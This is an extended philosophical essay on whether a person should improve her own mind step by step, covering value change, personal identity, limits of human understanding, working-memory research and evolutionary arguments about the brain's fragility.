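Agar presents the values at stake as human ones. Davies thinks the argument works better without the appeal to species. He imagines a young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalists are human, but she still has reason to resist becoming one, because her politics matter so much to her. Davies's version is more convincing but weaker, since it no longer applies to everybody. Someone who has never liked who she is might welcome the change.

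Davies thinks the worry has most force when it concerns the people someone loves. He compares it with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that there is reason to keep a beautiful statue even if destroying it would allow someone to make a better one. Friends are like this too, and someone who would swap her friends for better ones hasn't understood friendship. Agar describes two ways radical cognitive enhancement could end a marriage. If only the wife is enhanced, she may come to find the couple's shared pastimes too simple and relate to her husband somewhat as adults relate to children. If both are enhanced, they may develop different interests. Davies sees some force in the first case but points out that Agar gives no positive reason to expect the second. The couple might equally well discover new things to enjoy together.

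### What the unenhanced would lose

Agar also considers how radical enhancement would affect people who stay as they are. All science simplifies, because the full details would be unmanageable. An astronomer working out an orbit, for example, may treat a planet as a single point. Radically enhanced scientists could manage more of the details, so their theories would simplify less and fit the world better. As Brennan reports the argument, ordinary scientists would recognise that these theories had authority but wouldn't understand them. Someone would have worked out how humanity came to exist and its place in the universe, but ordinary scientists would understand little of the answers. Agar thinks this would take much of the meaning out of their work.

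Most people already take quantum mechanics on trust without feeling that their lives have lost meaning. Scientists might mind more, since many of them went into science to understand things. But the loss falls on those who don't enhance, so it gives the woman at the clinic a reason to refuse only if she cares about what happens to them. The argument also assumes a wide gap between the enhanced and the unenhanced, with nobody in the middle. If people enhanced themselves slowly and at different rates, those at each level could explain some of what they knew to the level below. After passing through several levels, the explanation might resemble a popular science book, which conveys something of the theory but leaves its readers unable to use it.

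Agar also worries that radical enhancement could create people with a higher moral status than ours. If a rescuer can save only a person or a cat from a fire, she ought to save the person. If radically enhanced people's status were as far above ours as ours is above a cat's, she ought to save one of them before one of us, and they might feel entitled to use us in medical experiments. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that beings with better moral judgment might instead decide that humans have been treating animals far too badly, and treat humans with more care than humans now show to cats.

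### Growing up, going to college and getting old

If a change in values were enough reason to refuse enhancement, it would be hard to justify sending children to school. Bostrom makes this point by comparing enhancement to growing up. Agar has two answers, which Danaher sets out in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014).

One difference between growing up and getting an implant is that children acquire their abilities gradually, through practice, whereas an implant might replace the parts of the brain that handle mathematics and make its owner a mathematician with hardly any effort. In *Human Enhancement and Personal Identity*, Brey (2008) explains that the effort might matter because people understand who they are partly through the story of how they came to be that way, and "I worked hard at it" is an important part of many such stories. This is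 a fair objection to the implant, but a weaker one to a series of small improvements that each take a few years of practice to use well.

Agar's other answer is that adulthood has a special role. An adult has the final say over her own life, whereas a child's plans are provisional. Responsible parents won't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however good her reasons, because the adult she will become would know better. An adult who expects to be radically enhanced is back in the child's position, because she has to treat her marriage and career as provisional until a wiser self can judge them. Unlike the child, she has no parents who can tell her what that self will think. If the wiser self is also planning an upgrade, her decisions will be provisional too. Agar fears that people could repeat this indefinitely and never reach adulthood.

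Danaher objects that this comes close to defining adulthood as the stage after which nobody should want to change. He adds that guides will appear once some people have gone first. Agar replies that adults have the final say because they can reason about how to live, even if they often fail to do so. Children do have to answer to their future selves, because most of them want to grow up. But an adult who has no plans to become posthuman owes nothing to an imaginary superior judge who would dismiss her love for her husband or for Jane Austen's novels. This seems correct, and it refutes the idea that everyone is already obliged to mature into something greater, but it doesn't help an adult who is tempted by enhancement decide what to do.

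Danaher also asks why the change couldn't be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar replies that dementia would be terrifying if it came suddenly, but is also worth preventing when it comes slowly. The example shows that a bad change doesn't become good by happening slowly. However, hardly anyone would choose any stage of dementia, while the woman at the clinic would choose each treatment because it appealed to her. Agar needs an example in which every stage is attractive and the result is still a disaster.

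Adult education is a harder test than childhood, because neither of Agar's answers quite fits it. Suppose a woman of forty takes a degree in literature. Afterwards, the thrillers she and her husband used to swap bore her, and the stories she wrote in her twenties embarrass her. She was already an adult, and nothing obliged her to change. If the values she held beforehand decide the matter, she had a reason not to take the degree. Agar could agree, but say that what she already wanted from the degree outweighed that reason. Radical enhancement would then differ from the degree in how much of her existing life it would spoil. I think this is the most defensible version of his position. Because it makes the objection depend on the size of the change, Brennan can accept it and still propose a long series of moderate steps.

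Getting old also changes what people care about, but few people see that as a reason to die young, most obviously because death is worse. Danaher uses this against Agar, because radical enhancement might turn out to be the only way to avoid death. Agar agrees that it would then be reasonable to take the risk, just as it is reasonable to jump from a car speeding towards a cliff, but he would still rather survive as a moderately enhanced human if he could. Ageing also means that refusing enhancement won't keep anyone as she is. Blackford observes that decline from one's peak resembles death in that it ends things one used to do and enjoy. A woman who wants to keep reading Austen at ninety may need a treatment to do it, and Agar would presumably let her have it, since he favours technologies that prevent dementia.

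### Schneider's objection

So far the woman has been deciding what would be good for her on the assumption that she will still exist afterwards. The philosopher Susan Schneider questions that assumption in *Future Minds* (2008), where she describes someone who buys an internet connection for her retina and extra memory circuits in 2025, then life-extending treatments in 2040. By 2060, several small changes have added up to a large one, and she is posthuman. By 2600 she is a superintelligence, and almost all of her is engineered.

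Philosophers call a property essential if a thing can't lose it without ceasing to exist. An espresso machine, for example, is still the same machine after someone switches it off, but not after it melts. If one of the woman's upgrades removes an essential property, she will cease to exist and someone else will have the sharper mind. In Schneider's words, such an enhancement "does not really enhance you". Anyone who went ahead knowingly would be doing something close to suicide. Walker found a similar worry in Aristotle, but Schneider concludes from it that people need to know what they are before they can decide whether to enhance themselves. She describes four theories of what people are, which have different implications for that decision.

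- On the soul theory, a person is a non-physical mind, and an enhancement is safe if the same soul stays with the enhanced body.
- On the materialist theory, a person is the stuff she is made of, so no enhancement may change that stuff.
- On the psychological theory, a person is her memories and her overall mental organisation. The material may change as long as these survive.
- On the no-self theory, there was never a person to preserve, though someone might still want the universe to contain more intelligence.

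Schneider thinks transhumanists typically hold a version of the psychological theory that Kurzweil calls patternism. The theory suits people who hope to move their minds into silicon, but she describes the pattern as including a person's reasoning, attention and memories, which cognitive enhancement aims to alter. Patternists therefore have to say how much of the pattern can change. They must allow some change, because otherwise nobody would survive learning to read. Until they set a limit, the woman can't tell which of the upgrades on Schneider's list, if any, would end her existence. Schneider adds that opponents of enhancement face the same problem, since any argument about what is good for a person depends on whether she still exists.

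### Weir's dilemma

In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Ralph Stefan Weir (2024) argues that adopting a theory of personal identity wouldn't solve transhumanists' problem, because they would have to give up something they need under each of the main theories. Weir applies the argument to people who hope to replace their nervous systems with artificial parts, and does not address milder enhancement.

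He builds on the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. A patient whose surgeons are about to replace half her brain with powerful silicon circuits will naturally ask whether the person who wakes up will be her. On the intuitive view of identity, the answer must be yes or no. On the revisionary view, which Parfit held, there may be no answer. Historians can know everything about the Norman Conquest without there being a fact about whether England was the same nation afterwards. Similarly, once the patient knows how much of her body and psychology will continue, there is nothing more to find out.

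One horn of the dilemma is to accept the revisionary view, which makes becoming posthuman possible because the posthuman needs only enough continuity with the original person. But Parfit argued that on this view, survival isn't what matters. Suppose a computer runs a copy of someone's mind, and the copy counts as her. If a second computer also runs a copy, they can't both be her, since they are two different individuals, and neither has the better claim, so neither is her. Yet it would be absurd for her to welcome the first copy and dread the second as if it would kill her. Parfit concluded that she should care about the continuity and not about whether anyone is strictly her. He thought this care should be modest and should shrink as the continuity weakens. That removes much of the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman, which is that she will be there to enjoy it.

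The other option is to accept the intuitive view, on which survival matters as much as people normally think it does. But Parfit thought survival could be all-or-nothing only if we had something like an indivisible soul, and transhumanists usually expect to survive because they think the technology will preserve their pattern. If identity is something beyond the pattern, they have no good reason to expect to wake up.

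Transhumanists could avoid the dilemma by giving up the goal of their own survival and wanting posthumans to exist for some other reason. Weir expects this position to appeal to far fewer people and to justify less radical changes.

The woman at the clinic can probably ignore the dilemma if she is considering a gain of only ten IQ points. The treatment would leave her about as continuous with her earlier self as a few ordinary years would, and few people who believe in souls think a memory treatment would remove hers. Over a long series of treatments, the revisionary view would give her less and less reason to care about whoever receives the later ones. But it would also give her less reason to save for her old age, and Weir himself says that a theory on which survival doesn't matter may have gone wrong somewhere.

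### Whether a small step is small enough

Even someone sure of surviving may not be able to tell whether she will like the result. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't learn any other way and change the standards by which they judge the experience. Blackford quotes Paul's question about choosing such an experience: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?" Agar answers that only present preferences count. This settles which values the person choosing should use, but she still has to apply them to a life she can't picture.

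Small steps help a person value a change in advance if they give her more of something she already has. She knows how she thinks after a good night's sleep and after a bad one, and she may have friends who are somewhat cleverer than she is. A treatment that made her as clever as they are would teach her something new, but probably not much. She has no similar experience to help her value a new sense or a new emotion, even a faint one. A step can also stay within the human range, and so be moderate in Agar's sense, but still be impossible to value in advance. Blackford's everyday examples of transformative choices include becoming a parent, and parents have no abilities that other humans lack.

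Blackford replies to Paul that people are already somewhat willing to change and can learn from role models. These replies work better for a new parent than for the first person to take a new treatment. A later patient might reply that she can take a sensible gamble without knowing what the change will feel like. She could find out how many earlier patients kept their jobs, stayed married or asked for the treatment to be reversed, and weigh those results by what she cares about now. She would learn a good deal from this, but not whether she would still enjoy her own company.

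A person considering an enhancement might learn more from a drug that wore off by evening, because she could try the change and then decide about it with the mind she had before. But if the drug worked well enough, she might be unable to follow her own notes the next morning.

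## Whether some ideas lie beyond human understanding

Someone might have trouble following notes she wrote while on a drug that improved her thinking. The notes might be so long and dense that she needs a month to work through an afternoon's thinking, or they might depend on an idea that her ordinary mind can't form, however long she spends on them. Everyone accepts that some thoughts take ordinary people a long time, but philosophers disagree about whether any are permanently beyond them. If none are, a patient human with good tools could in principle follow even a mind that had been gradually improved a great deal. If some are, people whose minds have been improved enough will know things that they can't explain to anyone near the start of the process.

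### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human beings can explain anything that can be explained. According to Fourmilab's review of the book, he thinks they can do this by persisting with guesses and criticism or by building whatever instruments and computers they need. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation of the seasons because changing any detail would spoil it. A story about a grieving goddess is a bad one because a different goddess with a different grief would explain the seasons just as well.

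Much of the appeal of this view comes from the theory of computation. Deutsch doesn't set out his reasoning as numbered premises, but the argument from computation goes roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
2. A mind is a physical process, so a universal computer could simulate any mind, including one far beyond the human.
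3. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out every step that a universal computer can.
4. A person could therefore simulate any mind, and no mind can compute anything that she can't.
5. Someone who can simulate any process can understand any explanation.
6. Greater minds therefore differ from human ones only in speed and memory, and tools can supply both.

The first premise is a conjecture about physics that Deutsch himself put forward in the 1980s. Anyone who believes in souls will reject the second. The third is close to a definition, because Alan Turing based his 1936 theoretical machine on a clerk following rules with pencil and paper. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) writes that some experts believe the human level of intelligence is special because of this equivalence between people and universal machines.

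The argument makes an unsupported leap at the fifth premise. Suppose the woman at the clinic had Deep Blue's program on paper and worked through it by hand. At one chess position a minute, day and night, she would need about 380 years to do what the machine did in a second. She would then have part of the working for an excellent move, and quite possibly no idea why the move was good. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* writes that in kindergarten he knew enough arithmetic to perform any computation one small operation at a time, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and couldn't have worked out a step he had forgotten. The best-known version of the objection is the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules in English.

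Deutsch argues separately for the fifth premise rather than simply equating computing with explaining. He thinks that saying another kind of mind could understand things people couldn't, even with every possible aid, amounts to saying that part of the world is inexplicable, which he regards as no better than appealing to the supernatural. But that doesn't follow, because a fact could have a natural explanation that only some kinds of mind can reach. People can understand how a thunderstorm works, for example, but dogs can't.

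Deutsch also points to systems that suddenly become unlimited after a small improvement. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get bigger, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number. He thinks human minds passed a similar threshold. The numerals show that such thresholds exist, but not that the brain has crossed one for explanations. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) more cautiously suggest considering a similar possibility, that animals are limited like an adding machine while human thought is extensible like a universal computer.

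### A dog's mind at high speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or machine. A single mind could surpass a human one in speed or quality. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly better at thinking, in the way that humans are better at thinking than elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

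In 1993, Vinge illustrated the difference between speed and quality by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Most people answer no. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later used the example to argue that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence. Yampolskiy questions the example because he thinks a dog might learn to play decent chess if someone had thousands of years to train it. He also mentions people who think almost normally with most of their brain missing, which suggests to him that brain tissue is fairly general-purpose. He adds that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it were fast enough.

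These examples help less than they seem to. The processor could recognise speech only because a programmer had supplied the program, and the dispute is over whether a dog could ever arrive at the equivalent. The patients had human brains. Yampolskiy himself says the matter will remain speculation until someone can run the experiment on an accurate simulation of a dog.

Deutsch could agree that the dog would learn nothing. In his view, people create explanations and dogs don't, and this is the only difference of quality between minds. He denies that there is another such gap above us. The dog example can't settle whether he is right, because it only illustrates the gap between dogs and people.

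The distinction also blurs when the speeds are extreme. A person who would need 380 years to follow a thought cannot follow it in practice, even if she has the right kind of mind for it. There are also tasks on which a better mind could not improve. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of draughts, which programmers have solved completely, so no intelligence could play it better.

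### Rats in a prime number maze

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides the questions that science has not answered into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) notes that rats can learn many mazes but never one that depends on prime numbers (for instance, one that requires right turns at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions), because they have no concept of a prime. He considers it a truism that people, as organisms, also have limits of this kind. The genes that enable a human to grow arms also prevent her from growing wings, and he expects that the genes that enable people to think in some ways likewise prevent them from thinking in others. He adds that people should be grateful for these limits, because a creature whose genes imposed none would grow into no definite shape.

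He also replies directly to Deutsch, arguing that the search for better explanations may be infinite and still have limits. For example, there are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is in Greek, and the infinite set of whole numbers doesn't include the square root of two.

This refutes the view that endless progress must eventually reach everything. Deutsch could answer that English speakers can learn Greek, and Chomsky could reply that they can do so because Greek is a human language. The comparison with wings and rats makes it likely that the human mind has some limits, but it proves less than Chomsky suggests, because it doesn't indicate where those limits are or whether any question that people care about lies beyond them. Humans can also fly in machines, and Chomsky himself notes that people using instruments can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees.

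In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn makes the more specific claim that people can never understand what makes brains conscious. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness, just as some natural process explains how life came from lifeless matter. He argues that human minds are closed to P because none of the possible sources of the concept could supply it.

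- People can't find P by introspection, because looking inward shows them their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain.
- They can't find it by looking at the brain, because the senses present things in space, with shapes and parts. McGinn invites readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would make it obvious why the brain was conscious, and he doesn't think they will manage it.
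- They can't infer it either. Scientists do believe in many things that nobody can see, but McGinn thinks they get the concepts by extending what they can see. They arrived at the idea of a molecule, for example, by imagining ordinary objects on a much smaller scale. Explaining what they observe in the brain will only ever require more physical properties of the same general sort, so they will never have a reason to introduce P.

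The weak point in McGinn's argument is his claim about inference. Scientists can do more than explain what a brain looks like. They can ask people what they are experiencing while measuring their brains, and then look for a theory of why the experiences and measurements go together. McGinn might answer that they would only ever find correlations, but he would need a further argument for that. He also concedes that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection, and he uses this to imagine a very different mind, perhaps God's, that forms all its concepts without either. But people already have mathematics, so they have at least one source of concepts that he hasn't ruled out.

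McGinn also argues that people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves. Someone born blind can't grasp what it is like to see red, and nobody can grasp what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. This argument doesn't depend on the existence of P, and it is the part of his case most directly relevant to enhancement. If he is right, and a treatment would give the woman a new kind of experience, she can't know beforehand what it will be like, however carefully her doctors explain the neurology.

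### True theories that nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of failure. They use "representational closure" for people's inability to produce the true theory of something, and "psychological closure" for their inability to grasp the true theory intuitively even when they have it. People can also intuitively grasp a false theory, as astronomers did when they thought that the Sun went round the Earth.

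Vlerick and Boudry's main example is quantum superposition, which they describe as a particle being in two places at once. People may never find this intuitive, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to predict accurately what such particles do. (Similarly, a computer can check a proof that no mathematician yet understands.) So even if people never grasp the true theory of consciousness, they might still find it, test it and use it. McGinn writes that the link between brain and mind strikes people as "miraculous, eerie, even faintly comic", and Vlerick and Boudry think he has mistaken this feeling for evidence that the theory is out of reach.

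This is a good reply to the appeal to bafflement, which McGinn's essay relies on heavily, but a weaker reply to the rest of his argument. When he rules out introspection, perception and inference, he is asking where the concept of P could come from, and he would deny that people could even write the theory down. Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind can understand everything.

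Boudry and colleagues extend the reply to tools and teamwork. A tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one as they can picture a cube, but mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces. On this account, asking what a bare brain can understand is a bit like asking whether humans can detect ultraviolet light, which they can do with the right equipment but not with their eyes. Boudry and colleagues think limits on understanding are likely to make each further advance take more effort, with no definite place where progress has to stop. They also think intuition can improve with practice. Experienced physicists often sense that an answer in quantum mechanics is wrong before they have done the calculation.

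It is easy to be wrong about which ideas lie beyond human understanding. In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They report that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and so, with their present biology, will never understand curved space-time or wave functions. The aliens would have been wrong. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but people acquired writing and mathematics and found ways to pool their knowledge.

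The story is a strong warning against confident claims about what people will never understand. It is weaker evidence that they can understand everything, because the history of science records only the ideas that somebody managed to have. As one participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* remarks, if there is something a human can't think of, then a human can't think of it. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, suspects that people are as unaware of some concepts crucial to understanding physical reality as monkeys are of Darwinism. Boudry and colleagues accept that some parts of the world may remain beyond human understanding, but they ask anyone who says so to show that no possible combination of tools would help. Nobody could ever show that, so the failure to do it is only weak evidence against the claim.

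The two sides disagree less about actual science than their language suggests. Chomsky describes how Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space. Later physicists got used to the idea, and in Chomsky's view they quietly lowered their goal from understanding the world to having theories of it that they could understand. Vlerick and Boudry would describe the same history as a success, because the theory was accurate and people could work with it. The remaining question is how much it matters to have the kind of understanding Newton wanted and never got. It hardly matters to someone building a satellite, but it might matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to become a different sort of person.

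### Five variables at once

Psychologists have measured at least one limit on human thinking. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed that what people can handle depends less on how many items they have to remember than on how complicated the relations between those items are. Halford told the University of Queensland (1998) that people can generally relate about four variables to one another at once. He and his colleagues tested this in 2005.

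Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science to choose the wording that matched bar graphs of invented results about everyday topics. All of them had experience of interpreting this type of data. In one example, people might prefer fresh cake to frozen, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. That is an interaction between two variables. A third variable, such as icing, might alter how much stronger the preference is, and a fourth might alter the effect of the third. Each variable had two values, so three variables needed 8 bars, four needed 16 and five needed 32.

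Because people might do worse on bigger problems just because they had more to read, the researchers compared each three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same number of bars and about as many words. They compared four-way problems with pairs of three-way problems in the same way. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three variables to four, and with five variables participants did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell as the problems became more complex, according to the University of Queensland (2005).

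A study of thirty people doing one kind of task is weak evidence for a claim about the whole species, but its result agrees with other work on memory. *The Magical Mystery Four*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, estimates that the central store of working memory holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. The study's participants were also experts, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their result.

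In everyday life people get round the limit by chunking, which means treating several things as one. *How many variables can we track?* quotes an example from an account of the research, in which a baker reads "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as a single step. Halford's problems were difficult because they were hard to break into chunks mentally, though this is easy on paper. Here are some invented ratings, out of ten, for a problem with three variables.

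| | Iced chocolate | Iced carrot | Plain chocolate | Plain carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Frozen | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Preference for fresh | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Subtracting the eight ratings in pairs gives the four preferences in the bottom row. With icing, the preference for fresh cake is 3 points stronger for carrot than for chocolate (5 minus 2). Without icing, it is only 1 point stronger (5 minus 4). The three-way interaction is therefore 2 points, the amount icing adds to the difference. Finding it takes seven subtractions and never requires thinking about more than two numbers at once. The same method reduces the 32 ratings of a five-way problem to 16, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. That takes 31 subtractions, which a patient twelve-year-old could do on paper, even though the experts in the experiment couldn't solve the problem by looking at it.

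This example gives Deutsch some support, because the difficulty was one of memory and a tool removed it. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, likewise argues that computers can extend scientific reasoning past the limits of short-term memory. But the twelve-year-old finishes with a number and very little idea of what it means, a result Vlerick and Boudry would call accurate but not grasped. The method also works only because somebody once thought of subtracting one difference from another, and more paper won't help with a problem that needs a trick nobody has thought of.

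Someone with a larger working memory might be able to look at a graph of eight interacting variables and see the pattern, where an ordinary person would need 255 subtractions to find it. Deutsch would say that she has more memory, while Bostrom might say that she has a better mind. There is no obvious way to decide between those descriptions. In practice, she might notice patterns that nobody else would think to look for.

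### What follows for the next step and for a distant one

If Deutsch is right, another ten IQ points would save the woman at the clinic time and effort but wouldn't let her understand anything that was beyond her before. Even a mind a hundred steps ahead could explain its ideas to her, if she had good enough tools and lived long enough. This helps her less with the decision than it seems to, because Deutsch also holds that nobody can predict the content of knowledge that people have yet to create. She could understand her later self's ideas only after somebody had them and explained them to her, and she has to choose before then. Whether she could reasonably trust a mind whose thoughts she can't predict is a separate question.

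McGinn says in a footnote that a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't solve the mind–body problem. However big our descendants' frontal lobes become, he thinks, they will be as stumped as we are if they form concepts in the same ways. In "Too hard for our kind of mind", a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor says the trouble is either that we aren't smart enough or that we are "smart in the wrong way". On this view, the woman might understand every step in a long series of treatments that each gave her more of what she already had, but they would never take her past the limit. To get past it, she would need a treatment that gave her a new way of forming concepts. That treatment might change her score on a test of memory or reasoning only modestly, but it would be the one she couldn't understand beforehand.

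If Boudry and colleagues are right that understanding gets harder gradually, like wading into a swamp, there is no such moment. People at each level could describe their ideas fairly well to those just below, and less well to those further down. The woman might have accurate tables of what a mind many levels above hers can do and how often it is right, but no feeling for what it is thinking about. Her own choices might also get gradually harder. The effect of a fifth treatment could depend on how it interacts with the other four, which makes five variables. Halford told the University of Queensland that overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of the task and then make the wrong decision, and patients presumably do this too.

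Mark Walker, whose defence of slow change came up earlier, argued in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy* (2002) that philosophy's hardest questions may need minds better than ours. Philosophers haven't converged on an answer about personal identity, for example, but this may have other causes. They have few agreed tests for their theories, and some of their questions may rest on a mistake, in which case a better mind would drop those questions instead of answering them. Vlerick and Boudry compare the puzzle about consciousness with asking how an eternal soul gets into a body and out again.

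Before the woman makes a large change to her mind, she would like to know whether a person survives such a change. This is one of philosophy's hard questions, and if Walker is right, she may need the better mind to answer it. She could ask someone who has already been enhanced, but she might not understand the explanation.

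## The case that self-improvement soon runs out

Even if no idea is permanently beyond human minds, a person who tried to improve her own mind step by step might not get very far. Changes to her brain might start to interfere with one another, so that the tenth treatment did harm even though the first had helped. Or each treatment might work but add less than the one before. The first worry applies only to brains, but the second also applies to tools, from notebooks to AI assistants.

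### A brain tuned to itself

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Algernon's Law* (1996) that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". He took the name from Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse that becomes a genius after surgery and then loses its new intelligence. In 2009 he gave a more detailed argument for why brains should be hard to upgrade.

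Evolution has tested each part of the human brain only in combination with the other parts, at roughly their present sizes and strengths. Each part is therefore adapted to the rest of the brain, and enlarging one part or strengthening its signals changes the conditions in which all the others work.

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which is caused by the loss of a small stretch of chromosome 7. People with it tend to be very sociable and talkative, and as children they show little fear of strangers, but many can't solve simple puzzles about shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are nearly normal, so signals from the front have more influence than they should. If he is right, a change in proportions is enough to alter how someone behaves socially. A surgeon who enlarged a person's frontal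 lobes because humans have larger ones than chimpanzees might therefore change the person's personality without improving their mind.

Deacon's explanation is only a hypothesis. People with Williams syndrome may talk well partly because talking is the skill they get to practise. But Yudkowsky also points to psychosis, which suggests that small disturbances can have large effects. Drugs, tumours or lack of sleep can bring it on, and some researchers trace it to a slight imbalance in the brain's chemical signals.

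The argument gets stronger as the number of treatments rises. The sixth treatment acts on a brain that the first five have already moved outside the range evolution tested. Five treatments can interact in 10 pairs, and twenty can interact in 190. If each new treatment had a 95 per cent chance of working well with everything already in place, all twenty would work only about 36 per cent of the time, and Yudkowsky expects the odds to get worse as the brain's tolerance runs out. He also worries that each change to a person's emotional balance could shift her goals a little, and that she might never notice. A trial might not reveal the problem, because some kinds of madness take a long time to appear.

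Brains do tolerate a good deal of damage and variation, however. Stroke patients often regain lost abilities as other regions take over, and healthy adults have brains of quite different sizes. The figure of 36 per cent is also too pessimistic for someone who can reverse a treatment that goes wrong, and being able to do so is one of the main attractions of going slowly. As long as the woman at the clinic stays within the human range, there are living people whose brains work well at the level she is aiming for. This is some evidence that the level is safe, though not a guarantee, because their brains grew that way and hers would have to be altered. There is no such evidence beyond the human range. The fragility argument is therefore fairly weak against making an average person as clever as her cleverest friend, but much stronger against going further.

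Yudkowsky thought that a superhuman AI might be able to upgrade a human brain by changing one part while adjusting the five parts that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. This is a problem for gradualists, who hoped to reach greater intelligence by improving brains, because they would need that intelligence before they could start.

### Why evolution left the brain as it is

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) argue in *The Wisdom of Nature* that anyone who proposes an enhancement must answer the "evolutionary optimality challenge": if the change is such a good idea, why haven't people already evolved that way? They take the question seriously because evolution has built brains that no engineer can yet understand, let alone design, and because doctors often do harm even when they are only trying to repair something. But they think there are three kinds of good answer.

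Evolution may not have made a useful change to the brain because the trade-offs were different in the past. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could have been fatal. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed both limits. This would explain why evolution had not already slightly prolonged the growth of an infant's brain, or given adults more mental energy in exchange for burning more calories, even if treatments that did so would be useful now. The same might be true of a treatment that improved concentration, since a hunter-gatherer absorbed in one thing could easily miss a predator, which is less of a danger to an accountant.

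Another answer is that people don't want what evolution selects for. Suppose greater mathematical ability would have led our ancestors to leave fewer descendants, and would still do so today. Someone could reasonably want it anyway, for her career or because she finds mathematics beautiful. Bostrom and Sandberg compare her to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. She does need some idea of why greater ability would lead to fewer descendants. If she can't think of a plausible reason, a treatment that increases it may have a serious side effect that nobody has noticed.

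The remaining answer is that evolution couldn't have produced the change, or hasn't had time to. Living cells can't make high-performance silicon chips, so the absence of chips from the brain is no evidence that they would be useless there. Selection is also slow. A recessive mutation that raised fitness by 0.1 per cent would take about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population. A useful gene that helps people think could therefore be rare just because it is new.

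The test suggests where to look for hidden harms, though it doesn't replace clinical trials. Caffeine and modafinil, for example, let people sleep less. Sleep saves energy, and people could make up for that loss by eating a few more calories. But sleep also does other things that nobody fully understands, and staying awake might interfere with them.

The test supports some kinds of enhancement, as Bostrom and Sandberg intended, but it offers less support for a long series of them. If the trade-offs have changed since people were hunter-gatherers, people can gain by moving to the setting that suits them now, but then that source of gains runs out. People who value mathematics more than descendants can keep trading one for the other, though they will presumably make the most favorable trades first. Electronics has no such obvious limit, but Bostrom and Sandberg say that radical departures from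 nature raise separate problems of compatibility with the evolved body. Yudkowsky's worry applies to these departures.

### Small steps can get stuck

Evolution can also get stuck at what Bostrom and Sandberg call a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though some large change would make them better. The human appendix may be an example. Before surgery existed, people might have been healthier without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed. Shrinking it gradually would have killed more people along the way, and evolution couldn't remove it all at once.

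Someone who takes only small steps, and only those that leave her better off, searches in much the same way as evolution does and may get stuck in the same places. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky observes that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs because no easy series of smaller changes leads to them, yet engineers build skyscrapers and cars. He uses this to answer people who think that evolution's failures show what is impossible, and it is a good answer. But it also suggests that the best designs evolution missed may be the ones that small steps can't reach.

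People do have one advantage over evolution in that they can plan. Someone switching to touch-typing accepts being slower for a few weeks because she knows she will get faster. The woman at the clinic could likewise accept a treatment that made her thinking worse if the next one would more than make up for it. But she would then lose much of the benefit of living with each step before choosing another, since her experience of the first treatment would give her reason to stop, and she would have to trust the clinic's plan instead.

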